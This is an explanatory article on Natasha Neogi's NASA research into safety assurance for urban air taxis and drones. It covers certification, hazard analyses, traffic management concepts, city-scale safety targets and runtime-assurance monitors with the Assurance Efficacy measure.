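# Natasha Neogi's work on assured autonomy for urban and advanced air mobility

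## What is urban air mobility, and what does Neogi do about its safety?

Urban air mobility (UAM) is the transport of people and cargo by air in and around cities, such as by air taxi or delivery drone. It is part of advanced air mobility (AAM), which also includes new local and regional air services outside cities. Natasha Neogi, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center in Hampton, Virginia, works on the assurance of these services. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for its use. The work is hard because developers want machines to take over safety-critical decisions that pilots and air traffic controllers make today. Systems that take over more and more of these decisions are called increasingly autonomous systems.

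The typical air taxi is an eVTOL, an electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Wasson, Neogi and colleagues (2022) report in *Functional Hazard Assessment for the eVTOL Aircraft Supporting Urban Air Mobility (UAM)* that 200 or more urban designs are under way. Some use rotors for lift throughout the flight, while others take off on rotors and then cruise on wings, which uses less energy.

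These aircraft rely on computers more than helicopters do. In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (May 2025), Neogi, Graydon and colleagues observe that every eVTOL concept then proposed had an indirect flight control system, in which the pilot asks for a motion and a computer works out what each rotor and control surface must do to produce it. This is partly because an aircraft with both wings and lifting rotors steers by different means in winged flight and in a hover, and many designs need a computer to stay stable, as Graydon pointed out in *Implementing the right thing in future aviation systems* (2021). Earlier studies had also found eVTOL aircraft hard to control as they slow from winged flight to a hover, which prompted proposals for an automatic hover mode.

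The other part is staffing, because pilots are scarce. Developers hope simpler controls will let people fly with much less training, and some compare the level needed to that for driving a car. A pilot also takes up one seat in a five-seat taxi. Air traffic control faces a similar limit. NASA's *In-time System-wide Safety Assurance (ISSA) Concept of Operations and Design Considerations* describes the present airspace system as labour-intensive, with little room to scale up for UAM. Still, UAM does not need full autonomy to start, and the National Academies' *Advancing Aerial Mobility* (2020) treats it as unnecessary for some types of service.

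### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Before a new type of civil aircraft can enter service, it needs a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design. In the United States, the manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree on a certification basis, the list of rules that the design must meet. Part 23 of the federal aviation regulations covers small aeroplanes and Part 27 covers rotorcraft, but neither fits an eVTOL aircraft with wings and eight rotors well. The manufacturer can use one of these parts and add special conditions, or the FAA can declare the aircraft a special class and combine rules from several parts. Wasson and colleagues warn against making every design a special class, because manufacturers and regulators would then have no common expectations. When they wrote, no eVTOL design had set a precedent.

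The list will in any case include a rule that failures with worse effects must be rarer. Analysts sort effects into five classes, from worst to least serious: Catastrophic, Hazardous, Major, Minor and No Safety Effect. The class determines the design assurance level, which is how rigorously the function must be developed. Engineers can measure how often a motor wears out, but a software mistake has no such rate, so the authorities ask for stricter development and checking where a mistake would do more harm.

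The safety target for air taxis was also unsettled in 2022. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expected air taxis over cities to be about as safe as airliners. The FAA was working on a scheme that accounts for an aircraft's kinetic energy and passenger numbers, and Wasson and colleagues thought it might produce slightly looser targets.

Certification also depends on the pilot. Equipment must alert the crew to dangerous failures so that they can act, and an analyst who rates a failure must describe how the crew will respond. Neogi and colleagues point out that such requirements presuppose a traditional cockpit, where the pilot uses the aircraft as a tool and is responsible for its safety. Even in a traditional cockpit, crews do not always react as designers expect. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE International to address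 this, but by 2025 the industry still had no agreed document on how to validate assumptions about what a crew will do. Makers of conventional aircraft can rely on long experience. Much of that experience does not apply to a human–machine team, in which people and machines depend on one another to reach a shared goal, and Neogi and colleagues expect that researchers will need to provide new evidence.

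### An air taxi loses its propulsion

In November 2021 Graydon, a colleague of Neogi's at Langley, presented slides on "partial, preliminary" hazard analyses of an imaginary air taxi. The slides don't cite an underlying paper, but the aircraft matches the one in an April 2022 report by Wasson and colleagues, with Neogi as the second of six authors. Graydon mentioned two methods, functional hazard assessment and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), but the 2022 report applies only functional hazard assessment. The STPA analysis may be in a 2020 study of eVTOL aircraft by Graydon and co-authors, which Stefana, Guskova and colleagues (2024) list in *Should I Board This Advanced Air Mobility Vehicle?* among earlier uses of STPA and related methods.

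The imaginary aircraft has wings, six to eight independently driven rotors, and seats for a pilot and four passengers. It flies up to 50 nautical miles between transport hubs in a large city, among tower blocks, cranes and other air traffic. The pilot flies it with limited help from automation because the scenario is set at a middle stage of UAM's development, which NASA measures on a six-step scale called the UAM Maturity Levels.

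The analysts look for hazards. In *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process*, Graydon, Neogi and McCormick (2024) define a hazard as a state of the system that, under worst-case surrounding conditions, will lead to a loss. A device with a bare high-voltage part is in such a state even if nobody has touched it yet. They prefer this to the definition in the current aviation standard, which covers any condition in which safety is "potentially affected" and would therefore include improving weather.

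Functional hazard assessment starts from what the aircraft is supposed to do. The Langley team chose four top-level functions: aviate, navigate, communicate and transport. Six people needed several meetings and more than twenty source documents to agree on them. The team then divided each function into smaller ones and asked, for each of eight phases of flight, what state would follow if the function were absent, late or wrong. They assigned each state a severity class and proposed mitigations for it.

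For the function "control propulsion", the phase of flight matters most. An aircraft that loses thrust in cruise can glide on its wings if it has a clear path and somewhere to land, which may not be available in a city. A helicopter without power can autorotate, using the energy stored in its spinning main rotor to soften the landing, but the small rotors of an eVTOL aircraft store too little energy for this. During the transition between vertical and winged flight, an eVTOL aircraft can neither glide nor autorotate. At those speeds, its rotors are becoming less able to control its attitude, and its control surfaces are not yet fully effective. The team therefore rated loss of propulsion during transition as Catastrophic.

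To see how this could happen, the team imagined a six-rotor aircraft with a Byzantine fault, a computing fault that looks different to different parts of the system. Corrupted data reaches one rotor controller, the rotors work against each other, and the aircraft goes out of control. Working backwards through this scenario, the team split "control propulsion" into computing the rotor commands, sending them and carrying them out. They rate a wrong action by the rotors as Catastrophic but a wrong command as only Hazardous, because each rating reflects what could happen one event later. Reading the table one row at a time therefore makes the command software look less critical than it is. To avoid this, Wasson and colleagues insist that analysts trace the chain of events back to its origin and mitigate every link.

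Extra rotors help up to a point. One 18-rotor aircraft stayed controllable with four rotors stopped, but rotors that must coordinate through shared data are vulnerable to Byzantine faults. Parachutes and energy-absorbing seats may save the people on board, but they do little for anyone underneath and don't address the cause of the fall. In their report, Wasson and colleagues reject them as a primary defence and concede that the industry had no sufficient answer to a loss of power, propulsion or control over a city.

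A failure can get a higher severity rating just because the operation is new. Loss of radio contact normally counts as Major, since every pilot knows the procedure for it. The team rated it Hazardous for the air taxi because no such procedures yet existed for dense urban traffic, and the pilot would have to improvise. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* (2023), McCormick, Graydon and colleagues, again including Neogi, raise the wider worry that new technology may conceal "unknown unknowns". The air taxi ratings are all expert judgements about an aircraft that nobody has built, and the team ran no tests. It considered single failures and the further failures they cause, but left several simultaneous failures for a full assessment.

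### Accidents in which nothing breaks

An air taxi could also crash with every part in working order. For example, as the aircraft gathers speed, the flight computer might slow the lifting rotors a few seconds before the wings can carry the weight. A functional hazard assessment might catch this as a malfunction of some higher-level function if the analysts had listed one, but Wasson and colleagues state that they left out failures that do not come from a function working incorrectly.

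STPA is designed for such cases. The analyst first identifies the losses to prevent, such as deaths or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams the control structure, showing who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could arise. In the example above, the cause might be a faulty speed reading, or an accurate reading combined with a wrong assumption about how much lift the wings produce at that speed.

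Stefana and colleagues show that the method extends easily to people and organisations. They applied it to a vertiport, a landing site for eVTOL aircraft, inside an airport. One of their five hazards was that airport and vertiport staff might fail to pass information to each other. For that hazard alone, they found 39 unsafe control actions and more than 150 scenarios. In one scenario, the vertiport operator sends out procedures and flight plans too late because someone has told the operator that the flight is delayed. This scenario would be hard to find by listing an aircraft's functions.

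STPA does not grade severity, though, and certification uses severity to set both the tolerable failure rate and the design assurance level. Its hazards also do not correspond neatly to the failure conditions in the tables that regulators expect. Graydon and colleagues said in 2024 that engineers were still working out how to use STPA for commercial aircraft, and whether to present its results separately or add them to the usual table. They advise mixing methods according to what the analyst needs to find. The FAA and other aviation authorities, with experts from NASA, have jointly studied whether STPA suits safety assessment and certification.

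### Neogi's roles at NASA

Neogi took a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and later spent time as a staff scientist in the Office of the Chief Scientist at NASA Headquarters. In January 2016 Neogi and three colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center held a two-day workshop in San Diego on how to assure autonomous aircraft and air traffic systems. They had a recent diagnosis to work from. In 2014 the National Research Council had published *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation*, a report on what stood in the way of increasingly autonomous systems, and Neogi's papers come back to three of its barriers:

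- Existing methods of verification are insufficient for such systems.
- Certification criteria do not fit non-deterministic behaviour, where the same situation need not produce the same response.
- Many safety standards protect the people aboard an aircraft and leave out those on the ground, who matter most when the aircraft carries nobody.

*Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016), which Neogi co-wrote, reports discussions that focused on the first two. Because nobody can foresee every situation an autonomous system will meet, many participants wanted to verify that it will never do certain things, rather than verify everything it will do. Several suggested licensing such systems on the basis of demonstrated skill, as states license drivers. One participant asked why regulators should require deterministic software for safety when human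 pilots are not deterministic either. The reply was that pilots are licensed, not certified, which left open what a licensing test for a machine would contain. In their summary, the organisers name human–machine teaming as the largest barrier to certification standards. They say the summary is their own selection from two days of discussion, so it records what specialists were worried about in 2016 and is not a survey of the field.

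NASA later gathered much of this research into its System-Wide Safety project, which responds to a 2018 recommendation by the National Academies. Neogi was a subproject manager in that project and a senior researcher at Langley, according to *Natasha Neogi*, a biography listed with the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics' 2021 aviation forum. She was also technical lead for "Assurance of Responsible Automation", part of a subproject on how automation handles emergencies in flight within NASA's Advanced Air Mobility project.

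The System-Wide Safety project is developing the concept of an in-time aviation safety management system. Large airlines already run safety management systems, but they mostly use them to learn from past accidents and improve procedures gradually. *Tracing NASA Contributions toward Aviation Safety Stakeholder Guidance* (Vidrine, Infeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a network of services, spread across aircraft, airports and operators, that would monitor flights, assess and mitigate risks, and assure the result during operations. For example, if a drone's position broadcast were fading, a hazard on the FAA's list for uncrewed aircraft, one service would detect the weak signal, another would estimate the danger to nearby traffic, and a third might warn the operator or change the route. Runtime assurance, which switches a system to a trusted action when it nears an unsafe state, could form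 part of such a service.

*Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a 2021 slide deck by Brat, sets out four levels of autonomy. At the first, a function only alerts a person. At the second, it acts by itself with a person as fallback. At the third, it acts with a person supervising, and at the fourth, it acts alone. NASA planned a series of demonstrations, with wildfire fighting at the second level, hurricane relief at the third, and medical deliveries and disaster response in a populated city at the fourth. The project chart in the same slides places Neogi's name beside this series.

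On 13 August 2026, Neogi spoke about all of this research to an AIAA technical committee in Dayton, Ohio. The aims in the abstract of *NASA Aeronautics Safety Research and Development* (Neogi, 2026) are predictive safety tools, real-time monitoring, and the use of artificial intelligence and simulation to find hazards before they become apparent. The abstract gives no results. It lists Neogi at Langley without a job title, and the titles in the AIAA biography date from about 2021 and may have changed.

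## What must be assured when hundreds of aircraft fly over one city?

In September 2019 Neogi gave a seminar at the University of Texas at Austin on certifying aircraft systems that learn. Neogi argued in *Safety and Certification Issues in Learning-Enabled Systems* (2019) that the scale of urban air mobility requires a change in how people pilot aircraft. Learning systems could share the work if engineers build assurance into the design. Neogi gave the example of an aircraft that loses its control link while flying over a populated area. Neogi presented an approach in which engineers represent the aircraft's knowledge in Soar, a framework for programs that reason and learn, and translate it for Uppaal, a tool that explores the states a model can reach. They can then check whether the modelled aircraft ever does something forbidden, and whether it eventually does what it should.

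That method checks the decisions of one aircraft. Neogi, four NASA colleagues and seven consultants from Deloitte considered a whole city in *An Initial Concept for Intermediate-State, Passenger-Carrying Urban Air Mobility Operations* (Patterson, Isaacson and colleagues, 2021). It is a concept of operations, which outlines how a future system would work and who would do what. Everything in it is a proposal that the team did not test.

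### Six levels of traffic

The concept describes level 4 of the six UAM Maturity Levels. Goodrich and Theodore's *Description of the NASA Urban Air Mobility Maturity Level (UML) Scale* defines the levels by the number of aircraft flying over one metropolitan area, the complexity of the operation and the reliance on automation.

| Level | Aircraft aloft over one city | What automation does | Typical service |
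|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No commercial traffic | Not part of the definition | Late certification tests and demonstrations |
| 2 | Fewer than 100 | Assists a pilot who is fully responsible | First paying passengers, mostly at the city's edge and in good weather |
| 3 | Fewer than 100 | Catches many common hazards, with people still fully responsible | Flights into the centre |
| 4 | Hundreds | Takes responsibility for specified safety-critical functions | Tens of landing sites, with flights in poor visibility |
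| 5 | Thousands | Keeps the system safe without real-time human help | Hundreds of landing sites and no dedicated pilots |
| 6 | Tens of thousands | Optimises the whole system without continuous monitoring | Flights from neighbourhoods, close to door to door |

NASA concentrated on level 4 because market studies suggested that UAM would be neither profitable nor open to the general public before reaching that level. Patterson and colleagues thought reaching it might take about 15 years. Goodrich and Theodore give no timetable and warn that UAM may not reach the higher levels even after several decades.

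### Why air traffic control cannot absorb the traffic

Goodrich and Theodore estimate that about 5,000 aircraft are in the air over the continental United States at peak times. A single city could have a tenth as many at level 4, and at level 5 it could have as many as the whole country has now. Controllers do not have the capacity for this traffic.

The flight rules are also an obstacle, so hiring more controllers would not be enough. Under visual flight rules, pilots avoid each other by looking out, which does not work in cloud. Instrument flight rules allow flight in cloud, but they keep aircraft too far apart for dense city traffic. Patterson and colleagues conclude that level 4 needs new or modified rules. Such changes typically take five years or more, and work on them cannot start until the industry knows what it wants changed.

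Some of the usual remedies for congestion and bad weather also fail. A controller can hold an airliner on the ground or send it on a longer route, but doing the same to an air taxi would take away the time that passengers pay to save on a short trip.

The concept therefore removes most UAM traffic from controllers' responsibility. It sets aside a volume of airspace over the city, the UAM Operations Environment, where every aircraft must share its position and intended route. A provider of services for UAM (PSU), a company or public body other than air traffic control, supplies flight planning, conflict detection and other services there. The available volume can change a few times a day, for example when a nearby airport switches runways. Controllers would normally route airliners around this airspace.

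### One flight through the system

Suppose an air taxi is to fly from a rooftop in the city centre to the airport. The taxi's fleet operator files an operations plan with a PSU, giving the route, times and alternative landing sites.

The PSU then consults the Flight Information Management System, a data gateway between the FAA's systems and the UAM companies, to check that the operator holds a suitable performance authorization. This FAA approval applies to a particular operation and covers the aircraft, the pilot in command, the rest of the crew, the supporting services and the places where the aircraft will fly. An operator authorized for a quiet suburban route could still need another authorization for a busy downtown one. The gateway also passes on temporary flight restrictions.

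Next, in a step called strategic deconfliction, the PSU compares the plan with those of other flights, including those using other PSUs, since all the PSUs in an area exchange data over a network. If two plans conflict, the PSU can suggest a later departure or a different route. The FAA approves the plan through an automated exchange. In NASA's *Urban Air Mobility (UAM) Vision Concept of Operations (ConOps)*, a set of slides on the same concept, the FAA then takes no active part in a normal flight but keeps its authority over the airspace.

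After the vertiport operator has boarded the passengers and confirmed that the pad is clear, the PSU transmits the takeoff authorization. It monitors whether the taxi follows its plan, and near the airport it places the taxi in the landing sequence and clears it to land. During the flight, aircraft also exchange data directly with each other, and each aircraft and its crew must avoid any traffic that the planning did not account for.

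A PSU in this scheme does much of what a controller does now, so someone must establish that it is fit for the job. Patterson and colleagues leave the method to future research and do not settle which services a PSU must provide to qualify, how it would demonstrate compliance or how far apart the aircraft must stay. The usual way to estimate collision risk is to simulate encounters between aircraft in realistic traffic, but no city has traffic of this kind on which to base a simulation. Data suppliers raise a similar problem, because the concept would let PSUs and operators use weather data from many kinds of sensor if the data meet a quality standard, instead of requiring a certificate for each sensor.

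### Automation that cannot count on a rescue

For aircraft at level 4, Patterson and colleagues want automation that regulators can certify as "responsible" for a safety-critical function. The developer must then make a safety case (the argument and evidence that the function is safe) that does not rely on a skilled pilot to notice and correct failures.

Under today's rules, the crew must respond to failures, and the pilot in command must understand the aircraft's inner workings well enough to intervene, for instance by shutting down one engine. With responsible automation, the propulsion system of an eight-rotor taxi would have to detect a failed motor and redistribute the thrust by itself, and the pilot would not manage individual motors.

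People would still supervise the mission, look after passengers and watch for signs that the aircraft or its automation was deteriorating. Patterson and colleagues call this monitoring "over the loop", as opposed to handling the controls. They do not expect level 4 to bring full autonomy, by which they mean flight without oversight by a qualified person.

Goodrich and Theodore describe how automation could gain this status. At level 3, it would plan and monitor flights and guard against pilot error, but the pilot would need as much training as before. Regulators would relax the requirements for pilots only after studying the operating data. But that data would come from flights with a fully trained pilot, who may correct small problems before they become failures. Regulators would need to be able to tell from the data which flights the automation could have completed without that help.

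### Three ways to crew an aircraft

Patterson and colleagues compare three possible crews: a pilot on board, a remote pilot with one aircraft, and a remote pilot with several aircraft ("e.g., three"), each of which carries a second-in-command. The third is an m:N operation, in which m people are responsible for N aircraft.

| Task | Pilot on board | Remote pilot, one aircraft | Remote pilot, several aircraft |
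|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling the aircraft | Automation alone | Automation alone | Automation alone |
| Detecting nearby hazards | Automation first, pilot second | Automation alone | Automation alone |
| Manoeuvring to avoid them | Pilot first, automation second | Automation first, pilot second | Automation first, second-in-command second, remote pilot third |
| Deciding whether to continue the mission | Pilot first, automation second | Pilot first, automation second | Remote pilot first, automation second, second-in-command third |
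| Looking after passengers | Pilot | Automation first, pilot second | Second-in-command |

Moving the pilot to the ground removes the only human backup for detecting hazards. Sensors and software must then handle a bird strike or a crane on the route, so they need stronger assurance. In the third arrangement, the remote pilot steps in to avoid a collision only as a last resort, because that pilot may be attending to another aircraft.

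The second-in-command can deal with a fire or a medical emergency and may have to act alone if the link to the remote pilot fails. Patterson and colleagues compare this with an airliner whose captain is incapacitated. But three taxis that share a remote pilot need four people, one more than if each carried its own pilot, and each second-in-command still occupies a seat. Any saving would have to come from shorter training for the seconds-in-command.

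NASA's researchers had also not agreed on when one pilot could supervise several aircraft. Goodrich and Theodore state that level 4 still requires a dedicated pilot for each aircraft, on board or on the ground, and they leave shared supervision until level 5. Goodrich co-wrote both papers.

### How safe is safe enough for a whole city?

NASA held a panel discussion on this question on 27 October 2022. The slides, *Expected Safety Level For AAM* (2022), list Neogi first among five panellists. The others were from Joby, Wisk, the University of Tulsa and Northrop Grumman. The slides don't attribute any statements to Neogi, so the arguments below come from NASA's presentation and can't be credited to her personally.

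Engineers often quote a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to the slides, when regulators wrote the rule for airliners, there was about one fatal accident per million flight hours. System failures caused about a tenth of these accidents, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner could have 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave each condition a limit of one per billion hours. For small single-engine aeroplanes, they did the same calculation starting from one fatal accident per 10,000 hours in cloud and assuming only ten conditions, so the limit for each was one per million hours.

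The billion-hour figure is therefore a design target for a single failure condition. It does not measure the overall safety of a flight, because weather, maintenance mistakes, pilot error and other traffic also cause accidents. NASA warns in its slides against equating the target with flight safety.

The next table gives this reference's own illustrative figures. If 500 aircraft are aloft over a city for 12 hours a day, they fly 500 × 12 × 365 = 2.19 million hours a year. That is roughly half the hours that NASA's slides give for all US commuter and charter flights in an average year of the 2010s. With 5,000 aircraft, the total over one city would exceed the hours flown by all scheduled US airlines combined.

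| Assumed rate | 500 aircraft aloft | 5,000 aircraft aloft |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours | One every 4.6 years | One every 5.5 months |
| One fatal accident per million hours, from all causes | About 2 a year | About 22 a year |
| 0.82 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours, the helicopter rate in NASA's slides | About 18 a year | About 180 a year |

A passenger's risk on one flight is the same in both columns, but city residents would see ten times as many accidents in the second. To keep the number of accidents constant as traffic grows tenfold, each flight must become ten times safer. NASA asked the panel whether a fleet with 100 times more aircraft must meet a target 100 times stricter. The slides contain no answer, but they include a warning that a very high target could stop UAM before it starts. They also include the question of why each new kind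 of flying should be as safe as the airlines when the public accepts greater risks in other transport.

Evidence would also accumulate slowly. A city at the top of level 3, with 100 aircraft flying 12 hours a day, would take about 23 years to reach 10 million flight hours. Even if several cities pooled their data, regulators would probably have to decide on level 4 before operating experience could confirm a rate as low as the one in the first row.

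### When failures coincide

If failures are independent, as when a bearing wears out in one motor, accidents would come one at a time. At an average of one failure every 4.6 years, two independent failures among 500 aircraft would fall within the same hour about once in 180,000 years.

Shared software breaks this assumption. If every taxi of one model runs the same flight control program, an error triggered by a certain combination of wind and speed could affect all the taxis flying through that weather. A PSU that sends wrong position data could mislead all its customers at once. No city would regard an event that brings down 50 aircraft together every 228 years as equivalent to one failure every 4.6 years, but both have the same average rate, so a target per flight hour cannot distinguish them.

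Patterson and colleagues expect several PSUs in one area to provide redundancy. This helps if one company's computers go down, but less if all the companies use the same weather supplier or software. NASA's slides on the concept do not specify whether PSUs would overlap or each have its own region. With separate regions, an area might have no second PSU to take over.

Accidents can happen without anything breaking, in a whole city's traffic as well as in a single aircraft. Patterson and colleagues call safety an "emergent property", meaning that it depends both on the parts and on how they interact with each other and their surroundings. For example, a fire could close a busy vertiport while 12 taxis are flying to it. Each has a valid alternative landing site, but eight of them have the same one, and it has room for two. Every plan was acceptable when a PSU checked it, and no aircraft has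 failed. Assessing one taxi at a time would miss this hazard, so someone has to assess the traffic plan as a whole. The paper's research questions include diversions of this kind and the division of responsibility between PSUs and vertiports.

### How a stricter target can backfire

Patterson and colleagues warn that stricter design requirements can make operations less safe if they add to the crew's burden. If a regulator required a dangerous motor fault to be ten times rarer, for example, the manufacturer could add a monitor that warns the pilot and then assume in its calculation that the pilot will shut the motor down. The calculated risk would fall, but the pilot would have one more alarm to interpret and one more opportunity to shut down the wrong motor. The researchers note that safety analyses often only partly account for human limits. They give no accident data to show that stricter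 requirements have this effect, and present it as a subject for research.

NASA's panel slides describe a related problem called "safety stacking", in which analysts add one cautious estimate to another until the requirement is far stricter than anyone intended. According to the slides, some risks are better reduced through operations than through design. For example, a route that keeps emergency landing sites within reach protects people from failures the designer never predicted.

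If the automation were responsible, manufacturers could no longer take this shortcut, because their calculation couldn't include a rescue by the pilot. The equipment would have to meet the target alone. Patterson and colleagues expect that complex aircraft over dense cities will probably need higher design assurance levels. Their warning therefore applies most to the early levels, where people are still fully responsible and each new safeguard may give them another task.

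### Traffic services and their rules in December 2026

Actual services are still far from level 4. At a congressional hearing in December 2025, the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee said that no air taxi yet had a type certificate, according to AIN's *U.S. Advanced Air Mobility Advocates Call For Greater Regulatory Clarity*. Wisk, which is developing an air taxi with no pilot on board, asked Congress for rules on autonomous flight. Its first flights would follow fixed routes, and remote crews would talk to air traffic control.

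Strategic deconfliction has reached the simulation stage. In 2025, at its Ames Research Center, NASA demonstrated software that coordinates flight plans before takeoff and compares demand with airspace capacity. The scenarios used simulated drone flights around Dallas and Fort Worth, and ANRA Technologies demonstrated its systems for managing fleets and vertiports. NASA's announcement gives no figures for conflicts avoided. The team planned another simulation for 2026.

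The FAA has proposed something close to a licensing system for drone traffic services. An automated data service provider, the drone counterpart of a PSU, currently needs an FAA letter of acceptance tied to specific waivers, according to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026). The proposed Part 146 would require each provider to get a certificate and then a separate authorization for every service, such as strategic deconfliction or checking that drones follow their plans, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. This would answer, for drones, part of the question about qualification that Patterson and colleagues left open for PSUs.

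The companion proposal, Part 108, would allow routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Requirements would become stricter as risk increased, and in the most dangerous settings a drone would have to detect all other aircraft nearby, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. The final rule's contents were not public at that point (Harrison, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, 2026). The rule was still under review on 3 December 2026, four days before the legal deadline (Ryan, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026).

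The most contested provision would, in some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position to yield to a drone, except near airports or over the most densely populated areas. The FAA reopened public comment on this point in January 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed and uncrewed aircraft will communicate and avoid collisions.

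## Can safeguards in flight make up for what cannot be verified beforehand?

A type certificate is based on evidence that engineers gather before an aircraft enters service. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022), in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, list problems that engineers may be able to address only in flight, such as untested modes, unexpected interactions with other aircraft, and decisions that software makes on its own. In-flight safeguards can deal with some of these problems, but only if engineers know what to watch for and have prepared a safe response.

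### A trusted fallback for an untrusted function

Suppose that a delivery drone must stay out of a no-fly zone, and that its route-planning software is too complex to verify in full. Runtime assurance divides the work among four parts:

1. The untrusted function, here the route planner, flies the drone in normal conditions.
2. The monitor repeatedly checks a safety property, here that the drone stays outside the zone.
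3. The trusted mitigation is a simpler function that engineers have verified, such as stopping and hovering.
4. The switch passes control from the planner to the mitigation when the monitor finds that the drone is about to enter the zone.

Engineers call the common version of this design a Simplex architecture. *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) treats only the advanced system as untrusted. The design can then tolerate undiscovered mistakes in that system, such as a planner, provided that the other three parts work.

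Neogi and colleagues set five conditions for this:

- Engineers can state the safety property clearly.
- The monitor is independent of the system it observes and interferes with it as little as possible.
- Engineers can demonstrate that the monitor checks the property correctly.
- They can assure the monitor and its architecture by conventional methods, to the design assurance level that the property requires.
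- The monitor has a higher assurance level than the system it observes. Otherwise it could be as prone to error as the software it is there to check.

A related technique, runtime verification, compares a record of the system's states with a logical formula and raises an alert when the record violates the formula. An alert alone does not stop the drone from flying towards the zone, so Neogi and colleagues also require a mitigation, assured to the level that the monitored function needs. Together, the monitor and the mitigation must guarantee that the system always returns to a safe state or never leaves one.

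This guarantee depends on timing. In an invented example, a drone flying at 10 metres per second needs two seconds to detect the problem and switch, and then brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It covers 20 metres before braking and 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 40 metres from the boundary. At 20 metres per second, the distance grows to 120 metres. An earlier trigger gives more margin but interrupts more flights that would have turned away in time. The switch can create a hazard if the two functions give very different commands, so engineers have to smooth the transition.

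Regulators have not usually given credit for such safeguards when certifying aircraft. In 2017 the standards body ASTM published a practice for bounding the behaviour of drones with complex functions, but regulators have only recently begun to consider such methods formally.

### Assurance Efficacy

Designers who rely on safeguards in flight need a way to compare them. Neogi and colleagues propose Assurance Efficacy, which measures how much a mitigation reduces a hazard's operational risk within a given architecture. The same mitigation can have a different efficacy with another monitor or switching rule, such as a rule that triggers later.

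In this definition, a hazard's severity is the worst damage it could cause, and its likelihood is the chance that it occurs in flight. Together, these make up the hazard level. Risk combines the hazard level with the chance that the hazard leads to an accident and how long the hazard lasts. A drone with a failing battery therefore poses more risk in five minutes over a crowd than in ten seconds over a field.

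The trouble starts when two hazards occur together. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| | Risk from hazard A | Risk from hazard B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Mitigation 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Mitigation 2 | 6 | 1 | 7 |

Mitigation 1 has an efficacy of 6 against hazard A and 1 against hazard B, while mitigation 2 has 4 and 5. If only one hazard is present, the better choice is the mitigation with the higher efficacy against it. If both are present, mitigation 2 removes more risk in total, 9 compared with 7. But suppose hazard A could kill people, while hazard B would at worst reduce safety margins. Mitigation 1 might lower the severity of A from Catastrophic to Major, while mitigation 2 might only make A rarer and leave it Catastrophic. Choosing the mitigation with the larger total would then mean choosing the one that can still end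 in deaths.

For this reason, Neogi and colleagues allow only a partial order, which can leave some pairs of mitigations unranked. Two mitigations are incomparable if they address no hazard in common. They are also incomparable if they reduce the same hazard's risk equally but one makes the outcome less severe and the other makes it less likely, because giving both the same score would hide that difference.

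The authors also warn against quantifying the concept, even though it is defined as one risk minus another. Nobody can validate risk figures for systems still at the concept stage, and rare events, unforeseen interactions and wrong assumptions about the environment can make the usual estimates wrong. They suggest looking at complexity, uncertainty and flexibility instead, but leave defining those measures to future work.

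They add that efficacy may serve as a proxy for how hard a function is to assure. One simple, independent mitigation may then rank above several mitigations with complicated selection logic. Used this way, the term covers both risk reduction and ease of assurance, which can conflict. A sophisticated emergency planner, for example, might remove a great deal of risk and still be very hard to verify.

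### The safeguards on a small drone

The paper's case study is a short flight by a small drone with a commercial autopilot. It covers four hazards: leaving the approved airspace, coming too close to people or structures on the ground, losing control, and losing a critical system such as navigation or power. The five possible actions are to return to base, land at the nearest prepared site, land at the nearest unprepared site, land immediately or terminate the flight, and hold position.

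Four functions, all separate from the autopilot, determine what the drone does. The Safeguard unit checks the drone's position against no-fly zones and the edges of the permitted area. Its developers built it to the strictest software standard in the system, so its warnings take priority. After an early warning, the contingency selector commands a hover until the remote pilot decides what to do. After an urgent alert, it commands an immediate landing.

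When Safeguard has no urgent alert, the selector uses a risk estimator, which combines data on the battery, the motors, the wind and people nearby. The estimator recommends an action, and the selector determines its own action from the same data and a table that engineers load before the flight. If the two differ, the selector's choice takes priority. An autopilot monitor then checks that the autopilot can carry out the command in its current state. The pilot can override the result while the radio links work.

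This logic is deterministic, which makes it much easier to test than software that learns. But the commercial autopilot, which engineers could not assure, still has to fly the hover or the landing. Ancel, Moore and colleagues report on later flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (2024) and acknowledge that a full implementation would have an independent, highly assured controller for cases where the autopilot cannot control the aircraft. The tested system had a trustworthy monitor but did not have this controller.

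### What the tests covered

Before the flights, the team identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases. It classed 472 as relevant failure cases, and 92 remained after it removed duplicates. The team ran those 92 using flight logs and a simulator, corrected the design errors it found, then reran all 92 and had the results independently verified. Most of the excluded cases were dropped because the team judged them not relevant, so a mistake in that judgement could have left a dangerous case untested.

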